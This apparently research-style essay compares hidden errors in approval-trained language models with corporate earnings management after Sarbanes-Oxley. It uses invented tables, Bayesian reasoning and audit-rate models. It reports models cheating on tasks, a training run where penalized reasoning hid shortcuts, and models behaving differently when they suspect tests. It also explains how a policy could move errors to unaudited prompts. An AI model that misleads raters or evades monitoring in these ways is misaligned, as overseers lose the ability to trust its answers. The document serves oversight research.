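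The same raters then judge the answers from both models, with the same time limit and without knowing which model wrote each answer. Researchers count the wrong answers that raters accept per 100 questions. They also calculate these answers' share of all errors, but the share isn't enough by itself because it also rises when training only removes visible errors.

A third model serves as a control. It starts from the same checkpoint and trains on the same questions for the same number of steps, but its grader has the answer key. Reward training with any grader can make a model's answers longer or more fluent, and fluent errors may be harder to catch. The control shows how much of the change would have happened even with a grader that has the answer key.

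The invented figures below show two possible outcomes for the policy trained on approval, per 100 answers to questions that raters find hard to check.

| Model | Correct | Visible errors | Hidden errors | Hidden share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 50 | 30 | 20 | 40% |
| Control, trained with the answer key | 70 | 16 | 14 | 47% |
| Trained on approval, outcome A | 68 | 12 | 20 | 63% |
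| Trained on approval, outcome B | 56 | 8 | 36 | 82% |

The hidden share rises well above that of the starting checkpoint in both outcomes. But in outcome A, training on approval added no hidden errors. It only left 6 that training with the answer key would have removed. In outcome B it added 16, and the policy makes 22 more hidden errors than the control. If outcome B recurs over several training runs, it is good evidence that the approval reward itself produced hidden errors.

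If the control also made 36 hidden errors, the grader's blind spots would be an unlikely cause. The closest thing to such a control so far is the set of models that Wen and colleagues trained on correctness.

Outcome B still doesn't show whether the policy has an internal representation of its raters, because selection alone would add hidden errors, and so would a policy that represented where raters fail to look.

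### How much each finding should change a belief

A calculation with invented probabilities helps clarify the different purposes of these tests. A policy's hidden errors may come from honest difficulty, from selection without representation, or from represented intent. Before seeing any evidence, a researcher gives these explanations probabilities of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15.

Bayes' rule multiplies each explanation's probability by the likelihood of the evidence, meaning how probable the evidence would be if that explanation were true. It then divides the products by their total so that they add up to 1. Suppose the concentration pattern has a likelihood of 0.6 under honest difficulty and 0.9 under each of the other two explanations. The products are 0.30, 0.315 and 0.135, which total 0.75, so the probability of honest difficulty falls to 0.30/0.75 = 0.40.

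| | Honest difficulty | Selection without representation | Represented intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| *Likelihood of the concentration pattern* | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Updated probability | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| *Likelihood of more hidden errors than the starting checkpoint* | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Updated probability | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| *Likelihood of a response to changed beliefs about the grader* | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.7 |
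| Updated probability | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.84 |

The concentration pattern barely changes the researcher's estimates, because honest difficulty predicts it nearly as well as the other explanations do. The rise in hidden errors makes honest difficulty very unlikely. Neither finding changes the odds between selection and represented intent, which stay at 7 to 3 in favour of selection. The probability of represented intent rises from 0.15 to 0.28, but only because honest difficulty has become less likely.

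The response to changed beliefs is 14 times as likely under represented intent as under selection, so it shifts those odds to 6 to 1 in favour of represented intent. Someone who started out thinking selection 14 times as likely would end up undecided. The response has to involve the errors in question, because even if a policy writes different code when its beliefs about the grader change, its false citations may still result from selection alone.

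All of this depends on the likelihoods. The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the final probabilities.

| Change | Honest difficulty | Selection without representation | Represented intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Honest difficulty predicts the concentration pattern as well as the others (0.9) | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Poor matching makes a rise in hidden errors more likely under honest difficulty (0.4) | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.80 |
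| Policies without represented intent often respond to the documents too (0.3) | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| The policy does not respond to changed beliefs | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.11 |

The concentration pattern barely affects the final result, although it is usually what first makes people suspicious. The false-alarm rate of the belief-change test matters far more. If documents about careless grading make many models careless for other reasons, a response to them leaves selection and represented intent equally likely. If the policy doesn't respond, represented intent becomes less likely but remains possible, since the documents may not have changed the policy's beliefs.

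Researchers can replace some of these guesses with measurements. Højmark and colleagues tried their method on models they had trained to please known parties, and Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney added known amounts of manipulation to real accounts. Such tests show how often a method detects what the researchers planted and how often it gives a false alarm.

The calculation also assumes that the findings are independent given the explanation. But the concentration pattern and the rise in hidden errors may come from the same answers, so counting both could overstate the evidence. This matters little here, because leaving out the concentration pattern gives the same final probabilities to two decimal places. More seriously, the calculation assumes that a single explanation accounts for all the errors, but a real policy may make some hidden errors because the questions are hard and others because training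 rewarded them.

How much evidence is enough depends on how serious a mistake would be. *How Test Power Impacts Research Relevance* argues that accounting researchers usually worry much more about false alarms than about missed cases, which limits the practical use of their work. A developer deciding whether to pay experts to check more of a model's answers could reasonably act on a probability of 0.28. Anyone claiming that the model deliberately misleads its raters needs to run the belief-change test first.

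## What happens when checking is tightened

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in July 2002, after the scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Companies then seem to have managed their earnings less through accruals and more through real business decisions. If trained policies respond to checking as managers do, a stricter grader should shift a policy's errors to wherever checking is still weak, and the errors should shift because the policy knows about the new checks and wants to avoid them. But a policy's errors can shift this way without that knowledge or motive.

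### From accruals to business decisions

Cohen, Dey and Lys examined 87,217 company-years between 1987 and 2005 in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, a 2007 working paper that became a journal article in 2008. They estimated unexplained accruals with the modified Jones regression, and counted both unusually high and unusually low ones because an overstatement reverses later.

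To detect operating decisions made to raise reported profit, the researchers looked for low spending on research, advertising and administration, and for production costs that were high relative to a company's sales. A factory that makes more than it can sell spreads its fixed costs over more units, so each unit sold appears to cost less to make and reported profit rises.

The table gives each measure's distance from its long-run trend, in percentage points of total assets.

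| Measure | 2000–2001 (scandals) | 2002–2005 (after the act) |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained accruals, in either direction | +2.7 | −1.5 |
| Unexplained production costs | +0.8 (not significant) | +3.2 |
| Unexplained spending on research, advertising and administration | +0.8 | −1.1 |

All three changes after the act are consistent with managers moving from accruals to real decisions. Companies that had barely reached a profit target, and so were more likely to have managed earnings, also relied less on accruals after the act. Among those that had narrowly avoided a loss, unexplained accruals fell from an average of 7.3% of assets before the act to 5.2% after it. The paper's combined score for real decisions rose at these companies, but the score is hard to interpret because it adds the separate measures together, so overproduction raises it while a cut in advertising lowers it.

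Cohen and colleagues don't credit the act alone. Investors, auditors and regulators became more vigilant at the same time, and the publicity may have made managers more careful. They also report that companies with more of one kind of earnings management tended to have less of the other, but part of this pattern comes from how the two kinds are measured. Accruals are profit minus cash flow, and cash flow is also one of the measures of real decisions, so unusual cash flow in a year pushes the two measures in opposite directions.

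Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, re-examined the study and supported many of its conclusions. However, they found that the trends over time depended on some research design choices, and that substitution between accrual and real earnings management was weaker after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A company that gives up a favourable accrual therefore does not necessarily replace it with a cut in advertising.

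Zang (2012), in *Evidence on the Trade-Off between Real Activities Manipulation and Accrual-Based Earnings Management*, found that managers choose between changing real business decisions and managing accruals according to their relative cost. The study covered 6,680 company-years in which a company had just met or beaten a target. According to a summary by Zang's university, HKUST, companies relied more on real decisions when regulators were watching their accounting closely or when they had already managed accruals in earlier years. Companies in poor financial health or a weak competitive position relied more on accruals, perhaps because cutting advertising does more harm to a company that is already losing customers.

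Auditors can have the same effect as regulators. *Is there a trade-off between accrual-based and real earnings management activities* summarizes earlier research which found that high-quality auditors restrained accrual management but inadvertently increased manipulation of real activities.

Managers have to take real actions during the year, but they can still adjust accruals after it ends, so they can use accruals to make up whatever shortfall remains. Suppose a company needs 10 more in profit to reach its target. It cuts advertising, expecting to save 7, and plans to get the other 3 from accruals. If the cut saves only 4, the company needs 6 from accruals, and if it saves 9, it needs only 1. Zang found that managers adjust accruals in this way. Whoever makes the adjustment has to know the target and how far short of it the company is.

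This order also limits displacement. If auditors announce in January that they will examine last year's bad debts more closely, managers can no longer cut last year's advertising instead. *The Effect of Managers' Mix of Real and Accrual‐Based Earnings Management* (2026) likewise argues that the order limits the mix of methods managers can achieve.

Auditors may also react when managers shift from accruals to real earnings management. In an experiment reported in *The Effect of Real Earnings Management on Auditor Scrutiny* (Commerford, Hatfield and Houston, 2024), auditors gave management less freedom over its estimates when it had used real earnings management. A manager who cuts research spending to avoid a dispute over accruals may therefore find auditors stricter about them. A reward model does not become stricter in this way unless developers retrain it.

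For a language model, the nearest counterpart to cutting research spending is giving an answer that contains nothing false but is less useful. For instance, if a new grader penalizes false citations, the model may stop citing anything.

### Hearing about other people's audits

It is hard to tell from company data whether managers respond to news of a check before it happens. Chen, Kelly and Salterio tested this in an experiment with 171 experienced managers who had studied for business degrees. *Changes in Audit Attitudes Keep Managers Honest* summarizes the experiment and comes from Salterio's school, the Smith School of Business at Queen's University in Canada.

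Each participant imagined managing a division and learned that its audit would be less rigorous than last year's. They then heard how audits had gone in other divisions, and had an opportunity to manage earnings in a highly questionable way. In some versions, the other audits were the same as the year before. In others, the auditors had tested more projects, sought outside evidence for what managers told them, or been more sceptical towards managers.

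News that auditors were seeking outside evidence reduced earnings management. More testing and a more sceptical attitude reduced it only when combined.

Simply weighing the gain against the expected penalty does not predict these results. The participants' own audit had become lighter, so their chance of detection should have fallen. The new kind of evidence also deterred them even when it was unlikely to catch more misstatements. They may have concluded that they could no longer predict what the auditors would do. A larger sample is less unsettling, because auditors who take a manager's word on 20 projects will probably take it on 40.

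The company was imaginary and the participants had no real bonus or job at stake, so the experiment is a poor guide to the size of the effect in practice. But it does isolate the effect of information, since some of the managers changed their behaviour because of what they had heard, even though no auditor had caught or penalized them.

### Random audits of a policy

Suppose developers add random audits to a policy's training, with experts who have enough time to find any error. A hidden error earns 0.8 if nobody audits it and −5.2 if an audit catches it. A visible error earns 0.2 either way. At an audit rate of a, the average reward for a hidden error is:

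0.8(1 − a) − 5.2a = 0.8 − 6a

When a is 10%, a hidden error earns 0.2 on average, the same as a visible one, and above that rate it earns less. This 10% limit is the extra reward for hiding the error, 0.6, divided by the penalty of 6, just as a manager's limit is the gain divided by the penalty.

The next table shows the results of applying the audits to the earlier question that was beyond the policy's ability, where 40% of answers start out as hidden errors. The KL penalty weight is again 0.25.

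| Audit rate | Average reward for a hidden error | Hidden errors after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8 | 88% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 69% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 40% |
| 15% | −0.1 | 17% |
| 20% | −0.4 | 6% |

A manager who only compares expected gains would stop misstating the account once the audit rate passed the limit, but the policy has no such threshold. At a 10% audit rate, auditing removes the reward for hiding errors but leaves hidden errors at their initial 40%. At 15%, one answer in six still contains a hidden error.

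A manager can do the calculation on the day the auditors announce their plans, but a policy formed only by selection changes only through penalties in training, which may be rare. If 1% of its answers contain hidden errors and experts audit 10% of answers at random, training penalizes one answer in a thousand.

Suppose each update to the weights uses a batch of 512 answers. About 60% of batches will contain no penalty. Those batches will contain about five hidden errors on average, each receiving a reward of 0.8. Training will make these errors more likely wherever the policy's other answers to the same questions receive less.

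If the policy gave 10,000 answers, experts would check 1,000 of them and catch about 10 hidden errors, give or take 3. The average reward for a hidden error would be 0.38 if they caught 7 and 0.02 if they caught 13. The policy therefore needs a lot of training before the penalties reliably outweigh the rewards.

Severe penalties don't solve this problem. If the penalty were 60 instead of 6, an audit rate of just over 1% would make hiding errors unprofitable. A manager who believed the announcement would be deterred just as well. But training would penalize only one answer in 10,000, and developers often limit how much a single answer can change the weights.

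A rate of 1% is realistic for some kinds of misconduct. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that in tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8%, while several other companies' models cheated at rates above 10%. These figures cover cheating on tasks rather than hidden error, but they suggest that audits of the best models would catch few cases.

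Developers could catch more errors with the same budget by focusing audits on the kinds of answer where hidden errors are most common. The other kinds would then get less checking, so misleading behavior could shift to them.

### How errors move without intent

Suppose a policy makes three kinds of hidden error on a question it can't answer: false citations, false calculations and false quotations. Each accounts for a third of its answers and gets a reward of 0.8. Developers then add a tool that looks up citations, which lowers the reward for a false citation to 0.2. They retrain the policy from the same starting checkpoint.

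With a penalty weight of 0.25, the new reward divides the weight of false citations by about 11. Their share falls from 33% to 4%, while false calculations and false quotations each rise from 33% to 48%, so every answer is still wrong. The other errors become more common because probabilities must add up to 1. The policy does not need to represent that false calculations and quotations are now safer.

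The result is better on a question that the policy can answer. Suppose 70% of its answers are correct and each of the three kinds of hidden error makes up 10%. After the same change, false citations fall to 1%, correct answers rise to 77%, and the other two kinds of error rise only to 11% each. The remaining answers gain the lost probability in proportion to how common they already were. Displacement should therefore be worst on questions that the policy rarely answers correctly.

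Google caused something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. The penalty could then apply to a shortcut because the model had mentioned it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

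During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning.

The comparison is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention its shortcuts less, but not that it caused the increase in shortcuts, which might have happened anyway. If shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of them, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46. Mentioned ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80, so someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking.

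Selection alone could explain the change. The odds that a shortcut went unmentioned rose by a factor of about 4.5. In the KL formula with a weight of 0.25, subtracting 0.38 from the reward of every shortcut that the model mentions would produce the same increase. The model might instead have worked out what the grader penalized and stopped mentioning shortcuts for that reason, but Google's figures fit both explanations.

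The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google avoids training its models directly against the systems that monitor their reasoning. That precaution makes sense under either explanation, since penalizing a model for admitting shortcuts favours silence about them.

Researchers may soon be able to measure such pressures more directly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for describing how different training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework could help separate a penalty's effect on how often a model takes shortcuts from its effect on how often the model mentions them.

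### When an announcement is enough

A reward-seeking policy may respond to what it believes about audits before any penalty occurs. Similarly, the late o3 checkpoint kept more of its promises after reading that its grader rewarded honesty, although that text was not about checking.

Evidence on announced checks is mixed. When Ozer and Nti told models that a human auditor would review their work, cheating did not fall significantly. Vaid's agents copied a teammate's cheat less often after reading a note that an audit had penalized the teammate. Vaid's result is the closest parallel to the Queen's experiment, because the agents had only read about someone else's audit. But they also read in the note that the cheat had failed, so they may have avoided it for that reason and not because they expected a penalty themselves.

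Models sometimes write about who might be watching. Mowshowitz quotes a passage in which Gemini 4 Argon tells itself not to hijack a compiler, because it would become a famous example of deceptive AI in a research paper. If that reasoning guided its action, the prospect of publicity deterred it much as it may have deterred managers after Enron. Mowshowitz also notes that Argon recognizes tests far more often than earlier Gemini models did, and that the evidence on how this affects its behaviour is mixed.

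If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, that deterrent can disappear in ordinary use, where the model has less reason to suspect one. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), OpenAI examined how often six models wrote that they might be in an evaluation. Depending on the model, the rate was between 57% and 83.7% in one test, but only between 4.6% and 23.5% in the real use that OpenAI analysed.

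The average audit rate can hide this problem. Suppose a fifth of the training prompts look like tests, and developers audit 60% of the answers to those prompts and none of the others. The overall rate is 12%, which is above the limit. If the policy can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart, hidden errors earn less than visible ones on every prompt. If it can, it will do best by hiding errors in the 80% of prompts that are never audited.

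Training could produce this split by linking certain words in a prompt to certain kinds of answer, as it may have done with the therapist chatbot and its gullible users. A policy may therefore behave differently in tests and ordinary use without representing its grader. Changing the policy's beliefs about which prompts developers audit would better test whether it does.

| Change | Policy that represents its grader and seeks reward | Policy formed only by selection |
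|---|---|---|
| Developers announce audits but carry none out | Fewer hidden errors, if it believes them | No systematic change |
| Developers audit in training without an announcement | Fewer hidden errors after enough penalties | Fewer hidden errors after enough penalties |
| Developers tighten one check and retrain | Errors move to weaker checks | Errors move to weaker checks |
| The policy reads that audits have stopped | More hidden errors | No systematic change |

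The third row gives the prediction that carries over from managers to policies in general. The size of the effect will vary, and errors may move very little if the policy has good answers available, but the effect does not depend on what the policy knows about the grader. Deterrence by announcement and a return to hidden errors when the policy believes nobody is checking both require represented intent.

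Developers could test the first two rows separately by announcing audits to one copy of a model without carrying them out, and auditing another copy in training without telling it. They should be careful what they announce to a model in use. A notice that experts will check every citation might deter false citations, but a reward-seeking policy can also infer from it that nobody has promised to check the calculations. The managers in the Queen's experiment responded most clearly to a kind of audit they had not expected, so a notice that doesn't specify the checks may give a policy less to exploit.
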